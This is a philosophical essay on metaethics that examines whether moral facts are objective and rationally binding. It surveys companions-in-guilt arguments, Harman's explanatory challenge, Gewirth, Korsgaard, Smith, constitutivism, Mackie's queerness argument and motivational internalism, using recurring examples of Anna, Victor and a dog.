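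Cowie, in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, suggests testing such arguments by asking whether the companion shares the suspicious feature and how much we would lose by giving the companion up. Giving up all reasons for belief would be about as great a loss as any, so most of the dispute is about whether those reasons share that feature with moral reasons.

David Papineau, whom Cowie quotes, thinks reasons for belief don't bind everyone. He compares them to chess, where a player "ought" to move her queen but people who don't care about chess needn't follow its rules. Others say that a reason to believe something is evidence for it, and that evidence is whatever makes it more probable. If so, "Anna has good reason to expect rain" reports an ordinary fact about probabilities, no more mysterious than the fact that smoke makes fire likely. Chris Heathwood adds that nobody can sensibly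 ask whether evidence for a claim is any reason to believe it, whereas people can sensibly ask whether an act that produces the most happiness is right.

Cowie doubts that appealing to probability avoids standards for good belief. We'd still need to know how probable rain must be before it's reasonable for Anna to expect it, and which of her beliefs count as background information. If the answer to the second question is "the justified ones", we're relying on a standard for good belief again. The urn example raises a similar problem. The same four reds and one white raise the probability of another red for Ines, lower it for Boris and leave it unchanged for Clara. To say what the draws are really evidence for, we'd have to say whose prior is reasonable.

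Some error theorists, including Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer, agree with Cuneo that either morality and reasons for belief both exist or neither does, and they conclude that neither does. They admit that nobody has a reason to believe their theory, but maintain that the evidence for it is excellent. In *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, Campbell (2017) replies that nobody can coherently reject reasons for belief in this way. He compares this rejection to G. E. Moore's sentence "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", which may well be true but can't be sensibly asserted by anyone.

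Cowie concludes that the comparison challenges error theory but isn't a stable basis for judging it, because too much depends on unsettled questions about probability and belief. That seems right. The simple parity argument about the age of the Earth doesn't depend on these questions, but it proves much less.

### Minds that have to get by

A critical review of *The Normative Web* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* contains a story about highly intelligent cows and seals that find a fishing manual. The cows admire its accuracy but have little use for it because they are vegetarians, while the seals treat every page as advice. The reviewer thinks facts about evidence matter to us as facts about fishing matter to the seals. Nearly everybody needs true beliefs, because whatever you want, you usually have to know how to get it.

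A critic of the parity argument can build on this. A mind that wants to stay alive, believes that the drink in front of it is deadly, and infers that it should drink up will soon die. Clara would last longer but lose money. If nine balls in ten are red, and she sells bets at 25p that pay £1 whenever a red ball comes out, she loses 65p a bet on average and puts it down to bad luck. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, where he says that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that learned backwards. Minds that have to function in the world are therefore under heavy pressure to use something like ordinary logic and induction, but Victor can torment dogs for years and still support himself.

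This difference is real, and it means that functioning minds are much more likely to accept logic than possible minds in general. But practical pressure applies to only some questions. Someone with absurd views about the age of the Earth can run a successful bakery, and mistakes about infinite sets don't put people in danger. A person may even do better by resisting a good argument if accepting it would threaten his job or friendships. So if a question counted as objective only when there was practical pressure to get it right, a good deal of geology and most of mathematics would not qualify.

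Practical pressure also favours some moral rules, because people who live together and share scarce resources get on badly if they kill each other or break every promise. But this pressure mainly protects those who can retaliate or refuse to cooperate, and a dog can do little of either.

The critic might say instead that the creationist baker is inconsistent. He relies on induction when he checks his oven and abandons it when he looks at a fossil, so we can criticise him by his own standards, which we can't do with Victor. Real creationists are often inconsistent in this way, but not always. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world with the fossils already in place, a theory that fits every fossil anyone could dig up. Most people still think Gosse was wrong, so they must think a view can be mistaken without being inconsistent or harming its holder in practice.

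### What moral facts explain

Animals that misjudge cliffs tend to fall off them, so the survivors are mostly right about cliffs. The cliffs therefore help explain what the animals believe. Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral facts don't help explain our moral beliefs in this way.

Harman asks us to imagine coming round a corner and seeing some youths set fire to a cat. You don't work out that this is wrong; you see it straight away. Now compare a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why the physicist had that thought, we naturally mention the proton, which caused the trail. To explain why *you* had yours, we need only mention the burning cat and your upbringing or psychology. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation. Harman's point therefore gives a sceptic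 a reason to treat ethics differently from physics without relying on Victor's stubbornness at all. (Debunking arguments from evolution develop a related worry about where moral beliefs come from.)

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that we use moral facts in explanations all the time. Historians might say that Hitler ordered mass murder because he was morally depraved, which seems a perfectly good explanation. Sturgeon also proposed testing whether a fact is relevant to an explanation by asking what would have happened without it. If the youths hadn't been doing anything wrong, they wouldn't have been burning a cat for fun, because burning a cat for fun is wrong. You then wouldn't have thought they were doing wrong, so the wrongness makes a difference to what you believed.

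Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass. A superstitious man who crosses the street to avoid a black cat can say that if the cat hadn't been unlucky, it wouldn't have been black, and he wouldn't have crossed. Given his beliefs, this is correct, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe in bad luck. Sturgeon has a good answer, though. The physicist's explanation also assumes a theory, because without particle physics a vapour trail isn't evidence of a proton. If we may assume physics when we test for protons, it's unfair to forbid moral assumptions when we test for wrongness. Harman's challenge then becomes the question of whether moral theory as a whole deserves our confidence, which an example of a single observation can't settle.

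Cuneo would add that Harman's objection applies to epistemic facts too, since we can explain why Anna expects rain by mentioning the clouds and her brain, without mentioning that her belief is justified. But the objection is hard to press against epistemic facts. Anyone who rejects them because they explain nothing is assuming that explaining nothing is a good reason for rejection, and that is an epistemic fact. Denying that cruelty is wrong isn't self-defeating in this way, so the parity between moral and epistemic facts may fail here.

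Mathematics is a more promising companion. On the usual view, numbers don't cause anything, so they can't cause our beliefs about them, and Cowie notes that philosophers have long struggled to explain how mathematical beliefs could be reliable. Harman thought mathematics was still better off than ethics, because physicists need numbers in their explanations. Justin Clarke-Doane, who compares the two subjects at length in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), thinks this advantage is much smaller than it looks. An ancestor who believed that one lion and one lion make no lions might well have been eaten, but we can explain her death without numbers by saying that there was a lion behind one bush and a different lion behind another. This is much as Harman thinks we can explain our judgment about the burning cat without appealing to wrongness.

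Clarke-Doane still doesn't think that moral and mathematical realism must be both true or both false. Two mathematicians who disagree about the parallel postulate can settle the dispute by agreeing that there are two kinds of geometry, each with its own truths. Anna and Victor can likewise agree that tormenting the dog is wrong by her standard and permissible by his, and that both standards are consistent, but they still have to decide whether to untie the dog.

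## Arguments meant to bind every rational agent

Several philosophers think Anna could still catch Victor in a contradiction. On their view, anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality, and a person who rejects it hasn't followed his own thinking through. A mind with a trapdoor isn't a counterexample to this view, because its supporters expect those who reject morality to be inconsistent. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a moral law binding on everyone would have to follow from the concept of a rational being's will alone. Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith made the best-known modern attempts to argue for it. Gewirth starts from the fact that people act for purposes, Korsgaard from the fact that they can step back from their desires, and Smith from what they would want if they reasoned perfectly.

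### From purposes to rights

Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) begins with any agent, even a burglar. The burglar needn't think that stealing your silver is morally good, or even good for him in the long run, but his choosing to do it shows that he thinks it worth doing. He also needs freedom and well-being, whatever he wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* defines freedom as control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced choices, and well-being as what an agent needs in order to act and succeed. Well-being includes life, health and food, protection from things like theft and broken promises, and whatever extends a person's powers, such as education and self-esteem.

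The argument runs in the first person, and any agent is supposed to be able to say it:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense of worth pursuing.
3. I can't successfully pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so they are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people ought at least not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
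6. In other words, I have a right to them.
7. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
8. So every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends step 5, that others ought not to interfere with the agent's freedom and well-being, by supposing that the agent denies it. The agent must then accept that others may interfere, and so that it is permissible for the agent to go without freedom and well-being, which contradicts step 4.

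Step 7 has a similar defence, which Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) illustrates with nationality. If I say that I have these rights only because I'm American, I have to admit that I would lack them if I weren't. But by steps 1 to 6, no agent can admit that. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have these rights, so every other agent has them too.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this would prove that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have rights, which is slightly different from proving that they have them. Gewirth thought this was enough, because what a rational agent ought to do is whatever he must logically accept that he ought to do. The conclusion also covers only agents, and a dog is at best a doubtful case. Gewirth gave partial agents rights in proportion to their abilities, though some of his followers think this was a mistake.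 To give the argument its best chance, we can have Victor target Anna instead of the dog.

Critics have mostly attacked Gewirth's move from needing something to having a right to it. Suppose Victor and Anna are adrift in a small boat with one bottle of water, enough to keep one of them alive. Victor must have the water, in Gewirth's sense of "must". He may still think that Anna is free to grab it, expect her to try, and plan to get there first. Gewirth would call this a contradiction, since if Anna may take the water, Victor may go without it. But "Victor may go without it" could mean either that Victor is willing to go without, which he isn't, or that nobody breaks a rule if he does, which he can believe while fighting for the bottle.

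Bernard Williams made a related objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). If Victor had to make a rule either allowing or forbidding others to interfere with him, he would have to forbid it, but he doesn't have to make a rule at all. Martin Golding made much the same point to Gewirth, saying that a prudent amoralist neither claims rights nor denies having them, because he doesn't use the word.

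Gewirth conceded that this objection would be conclusive if an amoralist could really do without words like "ought", but he argued that nobody can. If Victor knows that he will die unless he drinks, he has to accept that he ought to drink. He then has to accept that he ought to be free to drink, and therefore that Anna ought not to stop him.

"Victor ought to drink" is about Victor's reasons, but "Anna ought not to stop him" seems to be about Anna's, and Victor's thirst doesn't obviously give her any reason. Gewirth replied that Victor's claim on Anna is still only prudential, because Victor bases it on his own needs and doesn't assume that she will accept it. Slaves have likewise claimed a right to freedom even though their masters recognised no such right.

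But slaves who made this claim surely thought that their masters had a reason to free them. If Victor's claim gives Anna a reason to leave him the water, it is already a moral claim, and his thirst alone doesn't establish it. If it gives her no reason, then her matching claim gives him none either. He can accept step 8, agreeing that everyone "ought", for Anna's purposes, to leave her alone, and still drink the water.

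Deryck Beyleveld has spent decades defending Gewirth against this kind of objection. In *Williams' False Dilemma*, he accepts that the argument Williams attacks is invalid, because Victor must want his own freedom but that doesn't make him want Anna's. But he reads Gewirth as starting from a principle about means and ends rather than from wants: if something is necessary for your purpose, you ought to pursue it or give up the purpose. On this reading, someone who rejects the principle doesn't understand what it is to act. Since freedom and well-being are means to practically everything, Victor has to accept that he ought to defend them, unless he is willing to damage his own ability to act.

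Beyleveld then argues that Victor must accept this "ought" just because he is an agent, and that Anna must accept hers for the same reason. Victor must therefore recognise that Anna's will has supreme authority over what happens to her freedom, exactly as his will has over his. If he takes her freedom away, he sets his will above hers and contradicts what he has recognised.

Beyleveld considers the reply that an earthquake could also take away Anna's freedom. Nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so it would then no longer be true that Anna ought to defend it. Perhaps Victor can say the same after he has locked her up. Beyleveld answers that this would make what Anna ought to do depend on Victor's choice, when Victor has already accepted that it depends on her will alone.

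A game of chess suggests that the argument is still incomplete. White and Black each ought to defend their own king, and for the same reason, which is that they are playing chess. White can accept that Black ought to defend her king and still attack it. When he checkmates her, he stops her from doing what she ought to do, but he doesn't contradict himself.

Beyleveld would presumably say that chess gives no player authority over her own king, whereas agency does give Anna authority over herself. But "authority" could mean either that only Anna's will decides what *Anna* ought to do about her freedom, or that other people ought to give way to her will. At best, Beyleveld's argument establishes the first, while the right Gewirth was trying to prove is the second.

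*If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a more recent defence, warns readers that it is evasion to reject a step because they can see what conclusion it leads to. The warning is fair, and some readers of Gewirth probably need it. But the step looks just as doubtful in the chess example, where nobody has a moral stake.

### From reflection to the value of humanity

Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from people's ability to question their own motives. Her example is a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy it and nobody would know. She disapproves of the idea, but she can ask whether her disapproval is a reason to leave the will alone, and whether her wish to help medical research is a reason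 to burn it. Korsgaard thinks that people, unlike other animals, have to treat a desire as a reason before they can act on it.

Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, sets out one version of what follows:

1. You can't act unless you take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You can't take an impulse to be a reason unless it fits some practical identity of yours.
3. You can't have any particular practical identity unless you also treat being human as one.
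4. You can't do that without valuing your own humanity.
5. So you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all.

A practical identity is a description under which you value yourself, such as being a mother, a doctor or a Catholic. These identities give people reasons to act. A psychiatrist, for example, has a reason not to repeat what her patients tell her. You could stop being a psychiatrist or a Catholic, but Korsgaard thinks you couldn't stop needing *some* practical identity, because you are a reflective animal that can't act without reasons. She argues that if you take the reasons that come from your other identities seriously, you must also take seriously the need those identities meet, which you have as a human being.

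Korsgaard also gives a shorter version, drawn from Kant. She argues that things are important because they are important to us, so we must think that we are important ourselves. John Skorupski asks why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. An astronomer, for example, might think that the truth about the stars is worth finding but that she herself is insignificant. Korsgaard's answer depends on her rejection of realism about value, so someone who believes that knowledge is valuable in itself can resist the argument. Stern thinks one form of the argument works on Korsgaard's own terms, but he takes her case against realism for granted.

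You might also have to value yourself without actually being valuable. Korsgaard raises this problem herself and responds by comparing value to colour. You won't find the colours someone sees by opening his skull, or find value by looking at people from outside. Both can be found only from the point of view of the person who sees or chooses. She thinks that if everyone who makes a choice must find humanity valuable, no further proof of its value is possible.

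Even if all this succeeds, Victor has established only the value of his own humanity. Korsgaard says consistency won't get him from there to the value of other people's, and she criticises Gewirth for relying on it. Consistency can make Victor grant that Anna's humanity matters to her as his does to him, but he can grant this without her humanity mattering to him.

In a response printed with Korsgaard's lectures, G. A. Cohen described an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. This man reflects on his life and endorses it, and his identity sometimes requires him to kill people. Korsgaard agreed that the code gives him obligations, but she thought that more reflection would lead him to recognise the value of humanity, and that he would then have to give the code up. She is right only if valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing his victims' humanity.

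Korsgaard tries to close the gap by arguing that reasons are public. The egoist treats reasons as private, so that Victor has his and Anna has hers. Korsgaard compares this to the private language that Ludwig Wittgenstein argued was impossible. Suppose you use "S" for a sensation that you couldn't describe to anyone else even in principle. Whatever strikes you as S would then be S, so you could never misuse the word, and a word you can't misuse doesn't mean anything. Korsgaard thinks a reason likewise involves a rule that someone could break, and that any rule you can give yourself must be one that other people could in principle give you.

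She adds that people already respond to each other in this way. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are ignoring her. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't hear his words as mere noise. You realise that in his place you would resent the treatment as well as dislike it, and would think your tormentor was obliged to stop. If you think being a person entitles you to make that demand, you have to accept it from him too.

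Thomas Nagel and Skorupski both object that an egoist's reasons aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense. Anna can understand why Victor has a reason to take the water, and can even agree that he has one. Similarly, a chess player understands her opponent's reason for moving his knight but has no reason to help him do it. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that other people must be able to *understand* Victor's reasons. Korsgaard needs the much stronger claim that those reasons have some force for other people.

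Korsgaard gives an example of reasons that seem to be shared. A student asks to see her teacher now, the teacher is busy, and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow. On Korsgaard's account, they have reasoned together to one decision, while an egoist has to describe this ordinary conversation as two people privately consulting their own interests and announcing the results. Her account of the student and teacher is persuasive, but it shows only that people can share reasons. Victor is making a mistake only if he *must* share them.

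The claim that reasons are public can be extreme or moderate. Ayars, in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, considers someone whose project is to climb Kilimanjaro. On the extreme view, everyone else has as much reason to promote her climb as she does, which is hard to believe. Some philosophers, including Korsgaard, therefore defend the moderate view that her reason also has force for other people but doesn't always give them a reason to help her. They might, for instance, have a reason not to block the path. That would be enough to protect Anna from Victor, but without a further argument for the moderate view, he can reject it as consistently as the extreme one.

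Korsgaard's approach supports the dog's moral standing better than Gewirth's does. She thinks pain is the perception of a reason to change one's condition, and that we can't hear an animal's cries as mere noise, just as we can't hear a person's words that way. In her later essay "Valuing Our Humanity", she adds that we regard our ends as good partly because they are good *for us*, and that other animals have things that are good for them in the same sense.

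### What every fully rational agent would want

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) relies on a prediction about what perfectly rational people would want. Smith wanted to explain how moral judgments could be beliefs about objective facts and still move people to act. He proposed that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. On his account, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and has worked her desires into a coherent, unified set.

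So far, this allows Anna and Victor to have different reasons, since their fully rational selves might want different things. Smith rules this out by adding that there are reasons only if *all* fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. They could still have different tastes. If Anna prefers wine and Victor prefers beer, those preferences are part of their situations, and all fully rational agents can want people who prefer wine to order it. But if tormenting the dog is wrong, every fully rational agent, including a fully rational Victor, would want anyone in Victor's position to leave it alone.

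Smith's theory therefore ties moral truth to something very like universal persuasion, since deliberation in ideal conditions would have to bring every fully rational agent to the same desires. Gewirth and Korsgaard think that people who reject morality are mistaken about what they are already committed to. Smith's claim is closer to a prediction about what rational agents would come to desire, so it needs evidence.

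Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery, and hardly anybody defends it now. Where disagreement persists, we can often blame ignorance, prejudice or unreasoned deference to authority. He thought the best explanation for this was that good reasoning leads people toward the same moral truths. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes him as claiming we have reason for "some confidence" in convergence, but argues that he hasn't justified that confidence.

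The evidence is weaker than it looks. Armies and governments did much to end slavery, so the present agreement isn't purely a result of argument. More importantly, everyone who took part was human, and most humans start out with some sympathy for others and some dislike of unfairness. If better information and clearer thinking lead them to similar conclusions, we can infer little from that about rational agents who start out with neither of those feelings.

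Evidence is also less help with desires than with beliefs. A seventh red ball would force Boris to give up his theory about the urn, but no ball drawn from it could contradict a desire. Victor can learn everything there is to know about pain in dogs and still find it funny.

Smith can reply that Victor also has to make his desires coherent. But coherence can make people disagree more. Suppose Anna cares a little more about strangers than about her family, while her brother cares a little more about the family. Each could make their desires simpler and more unified by treating the stronger concern as the rule and the weaker one as an exception. They would then disagree more than before.

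Gilbert Harman offered a successful criminal as a counterexample. The criminal belongs to an organisation whose members don't harm each other, and he sees no reason to spare anyone else. Smith called him arrogant for sticking to his opinion when almost everybody else disagrees. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* finds this answer inadequate. On Smith's account, if even one person can be fully rational and still not want to act morally, we should doubt that there are any moral facts. A criminal could be that person without being arrogant. He could listen carefully to his critics, check every belief they question, and still not want what they want.

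It would be very strange if the wrongness of cruelty depended on whether one coherent eccentric exists somewhere. Someone who accepts Smith's definition of a reason but not his forecast must conclude that nobody has a reason to avoid cruelty. Most people would rather give up the definition. They could say that reasons differ from one agent to another, in which case Victor may have no reason to stop, or that cruelty is wrong regardless of what fully rational agents would want. Sobel argues that Smith hasn't shown that reasons require convergence, so the failure of the forecast might not undermine morality at all.

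In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of how we can criticise a person's most basic desires and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. In papers from the last fifteen years or so, he has argued that an ideal agent needs to be able to learn about the world and satisfy her desires, and can't rely on these abilities unless other agents, and her own later self, leave them intact. He concludes that ideal agents would all want to help each other exercise these abilities and not to interfere.

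### Why be an agent?

This brings Smith closer to Gewirth and Korsgaard. All three now belong, at least roughly, to constitutivism, which Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes as a family of views that try to ground all norms in what is constitutive of action, meaning whatever something must have to count as an action. In chess, for example, you aren't playing unless you follow the rules for moving the pieces. If acting had similar rules and morality followed from them, Victor couldn't torment anybody without breaking the rules of acting.

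David Enoch made the best-known objection to this strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagined a shmagent, a being very like an agent but without the aim or commitment that constitutivists say every agent must have. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as acting without valuing humanity. The shmagent can accept that he isn't an agent and that his movements aren't actions, and still ask why he should care. The rules of chess give you no reason to move your bishop diagonally unless you have some reason to play chess. Enoch concluded that the rules of agency likewise can't be the source of all reasons, because we would first need a reason to be agents.

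Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that nobody can leave agency the way a player can leave a game of chess. Someone who stops playing chess to go for a walk is still acting for reasons, and agency includes every other activity a person might choose. It even includes questioning agency, since someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do. David Velleman, another constitutivist, made a similar reply in *How We Get Along* (2009). He thought that a demand for reasons makes sense only within practical reasoning, so nobody can make it from outside.

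Enoch doesn't think this reply is enough, since a game's rules don't gain authority merely because you can't leave the game. A man born in a prison camp can reasonably ask whether he ought to obey its rules, even if he'll never get out. The reply also doesn't work against a shmagent who never asks for a reason and carries on as before, since it shows only that nobody is arguing with him.

Other defenders think the debate went wrong by focusing on whether anyone can escape agency. Silverstein (2015) argues in *The Shmagency Question* that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. He denies that this authority depends on agency validating itself, so he considers worries about circularity irrelevant. Paakkunainen (2018) argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that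 agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since a father has reason to feed his children whether or not he had any good reason to become one.

So constitutivists probably don't have to prove that we should be agents, but they still have to show that agency involves enough to rule out what Victor does. The more they include in agency, the easier it becomes to do without. Nobody can avoid agency if it only means choosing means to ends, but Victor does that very well when he torments the dog. If agency also means valuing every person's humanity, it rules out robbing Anna, but a shmagent a lot like Victor could plan, learn, talk and pursue his goals without being an agent in this sense, and he could still take her savings.

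### Being inconsistent and being moved

Suppose one of these arguments works, and Victor does contradict himself when he robs Anna. A Pomona College course page, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019*, raises a doubt about Gewirth's approach. People should feel guilty when they do something wrong, but not when they make a mistake in logic, so it would be odd if doing wrong were a kind of logical mistake. Victor might be only a little embarrassed by the proof, as he would be by an error in his accounts, and still keep the money.

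Neither Gewirth nor Korsgaard promised that their arguments would change what everyone does. Gewirth writes that when an agent first claims his prudential right, there is no assurance that others will comply with it. Korsgaard, borrowing Joseph Butler's eighteenth-century distinction between power and authority, holds that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power. When we reflect, we can't help thinking we ought to do what we have concluded we have reason to do, but we often do something else and feel bad about it.

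The gap is smaller for rational agents, because a proof that rejecting morality is contradictory would persuade every consistent reasoner who followed it, at least to believe its conclusion. But Victor is an ordinary person, and ordinary people tolerate a fair number of contradictions. With the proof, Anna could say exactly what mistake he is making, which she hasn't been able to do so far. Whether he then stopped would depend on how much he minded being inconsistent, and on whether believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it.

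## Whether judging an act wrong must motivate

Suppose Victor follows one of these proofs to the end and tells Anna, "You're right, it's wrong, and I don't care." She seems to have changed only his belief. Motivational internalists doubt that she has changed even that, because they think anyone who sincerely judged the act wrong would feel at least a little reluctance to continue. Externalists think Victor may sincerely judge it wrong and feel no reluctance at all.

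If internalism is true, an argument that convinced every listener that cruelty is wrong would also give every listener some motive to avoid it, though perhaps a weak one. If externalism is true, whether the argument motivates a listener also depends on something else about him, such as sympathy, which he may lack. One of the best-known arguments against moral facts also relies on a link between morality and motive, but a much stronger link than most internalists accept.

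### Mackie's argument from queerness

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie defended error theory partly by pointing to moral disagreement between societies, as relativists do. He also argued that objective values would be "queer", in the old sense of very strange.

His model was Plato's Form of the Good. As Mackie reads the *Republic*, Plato trusts philosopher-kings with unchecked power because people who know the good will pursue it, whatever else they feel like doing. Mackie didn't believe in the Form of the Good, but he thought Plato was right about what an objective value would have to be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) quotes his claim that an objective good "would be sought by anyone who was acquainted with it". Applied to wrongness, the argument runs:

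1. People who call an act wrong mean to state an objective fact about it.
2. If an act were objectively wrong, anyone who knew this would be moved to avoid it, whatever they already wanted. (This premise ties objectivity to motive.)
3. Nothing in nature moves everyone who knows about it, whatever they already want.
4. So no act is objectively wrong.
5. So people who call an act wrong are always mistaken.

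Premise 3 is hard to deny. Knowing that a drink is poisonous stops most people from drinking it, but only because they want to live. We can also describe a possible mind that accepts Anna's conclusion about cruelty and then behaves as it did before. Given premise 2, the mere possibility of that mind would show that cruelty isn't objectively wrong, which is a good reason to doubt premise 2.

Korsgaard denies premise 3. She agrees with Mackie that there are no values of Plato's kind, but says the world is full of people and other animals that can tell us what to do and make us do it. A crying child has this effect on most adults. But Victor hears the dog and isn't moved, so the dog doesn't move everyone who knows about it either.

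Most realists reject premise 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly deny that grasping a moral requirement would override every contrary desire. A person might see that she ought to visit her sick father but stay in bed because she is depressed or weak-willed, and a realist has no reason to think this makes the requirement less real. Lillehammer's *The Argument from Queerness* describes two ways to weaken the link between moral judgment and motivation. Externalists deny that judging something valuable is intrinsically connected to being motivated. Some rationalists say that the judgment has to motivate you only if you are practically rational.

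If we rewrite premise 2 the rationalists' way, premise 3 must change too, to say that nothing moves every *rational* person who knows about it. This is far less obvious than the original, and Gewirth, Korsgaard and Smith have all tried to show that morality is a counterexample. Mackie's argument would then depend on how well their arguments work.

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on motives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Richard Joyce distinguishes two illustrations that Mackie gave. One is Plato's Form of the Good, which makes people act. The other comes from Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that some situations *demand* certain actions. A demand can fail to motivate, as a speed limit does when drivers ignore it. Joyce thinks Clarke's view is arguably the fairer guide to what Mackie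 found strange, which was a reason to act that doesn't depend on the agent's desires or on any human institution. On this reading, Victor's indifference is irrelevant, and the argument depends on whether there are external reasons, which would apply to him whatever he cared about.

### Smith's puzzle

Mackie looked for the pull of morality in the values themselves. Most philosophers since have looked for it in the act of judging, and this leads to the puzzle that gave Smith's *The Moral Problem* its title. It consists of three claims:

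1. Moral judgments are beliefs about objective facts.
2. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it.
3. Beliefs alone never motivate anyone, because motivation also takes a desire.

Claim 1 looks right because Anna and Victor argue about the dog as if one of them had to be mistaken, which is how people argue about facts. Claim 2 is internalism, and it fits how most of us would react to a man who called meat-eating murder and then cheerfully ordered a steak. We would suspect that he didn't really think it was murder.

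Claim 3 is called the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. Its best support comes from a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call their direction of fit. A belief ought to change to match the world, while a desire aims at changing the world to match it. If you believe the dog is asleep and then see it running about, you ought to drop your belief. If you *want* the dog to be asleep, seeing it run about doesn't count against your desire, and you might try to calm it down. It is therefore hard to see how a belief could motivate you in the way a desire does.

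The three claims can't all be true as they stand. If a belief never motivates without a separate desire, someone could have the belief and lack the desire, so a judgment that can't exist without a motive isn't a belief. Error theory doesn't solve the puzzle, because a false belief that people act on is just as puzzling as a true one. Defenders of each main position reject or weaken at least one of the claims, so they treat Victor's "it's wrong, and I don't care" differently.

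| Position | Claim given up | What it implies about Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivism | Moral judgments are beliefs. | He hasn't judged the act wrong, because that would mean having an attitude against it. |
| Externalism (David Brink, Peter Railton) | Judging an act wrong necessarily motivates. | He may mean what he says. |
| Anti-Humean internalism (John McDowell) | Beliefs alone never motivate. | He doesn't fully grasp that the act is wrong. |
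| Russ Shafer-Landau's realism | Both claims about motivation. | His belief could have moved him without any prior desire, but something has blocked it. |
| Smith's rationalism | None, but judging an act wrong has to motivate only rational people. | He is irrational. |

Opponents of the Humean theory disagree about how a belief could motivate. Some think the belief that you ought to keep a promise moves you directly, while others think it produces a new desire, which then moves you. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions another option, that moral judgments are a third kind of attitude with some features of beliefs and some of desires.

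Smith keeps all three claims by applying his account of reasons, on which judging that you ought to leave the dog alone is believing that your fully rational self would want you to. If you believe that but have no desire to leave it alone, your attitudes are incoherent. So the belief doesn't motivate you by itself, but rationality requires you to have the desire as well.

Adina Roskies has objected that this may be true only by definition. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what you judge best, the claim is trivially true and an externalist can agree with it. To say something externalists would deny, Smith needs an independent account of what is wrong with Victor's reasoning, which is what Anna has been looking for.

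Jon Tresan has suggested a different solution, which treats claim 2 as a claim about how we classify beliefs. Nobody is an uncle without a niece or nephew, but being an uncle doesn't cause anyone to have one. In the same way, we might call a belief "moral" only when a motive accompanies it. Internalism would then be compatible with almost any view on which moral judgments are beliefs, including realism. But this wouldn't help Anna. If her argument gave Victor the belief without the motive, she could say that he didn't yet have a *moral* belief, but he would still go back to the dog.

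### Changing one's mind

Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motives change when their moral judgments change. Suppose a woman has been protesting outside an abortion clinic, but comes to believe after talking with a friend that abortion is permissible. If she is a good and strong-willed person, we expect her to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this easily, because on this view the motive comes with the judgment.

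Smith thinks an externalist can explain this change in motivation only by supposing that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. On this account, the woman stops wanting to protest because she no longer thinks protesting is right. Smith calls this desire "a fetish or moral vice". He says good people care directly about justice and about the welfare of those they love, and don't help a friend merely because helping is right.

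Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that someone with a general desire to do right can have other desires too. A woman might first visit a lonely neighbour because she thinks she ought to, and later go because she likes him. David Copp adds that a good person may be disposed to want whatever she comes to believe is right, without deriving that want from a general desire to do right.

The externalists seem to have the stronger argument. When you don't yet know what you ought to do, you can't be moved by the details of the right answer, and wanting to get it right is not a vice. The woman outside the clinic presumably listened to her friend because she cared about whether her protests were right. Smith's argument shows at most that good people's motives follow their judgments, not that Victor's must.

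### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but doesn't care. Internalism implies that there can't be any amoralists, at least among people whose minds are working normally. Bromwich (2013) notes that opponents of internalism point to everyday examples, including psychopaths and people with depression. Most internalists therefore allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat the motive to avoid the act. They also allow that a stronger desire can outweigh it, so Victor's going back to the dog isn't a counterexample by itself. A counterexample would have to be a clear-headed person who judges the act wrong and feels no reluctance at all.

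R. M. Hare replied that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong". An unrepentant burglar who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was wrong. An atheist archaeologist can likewise explain that the inner room of a temple was holier than the courtyard. She uses the word correctly and may know more about the subject than the worshippers did, but she doesn't think any room is holy.

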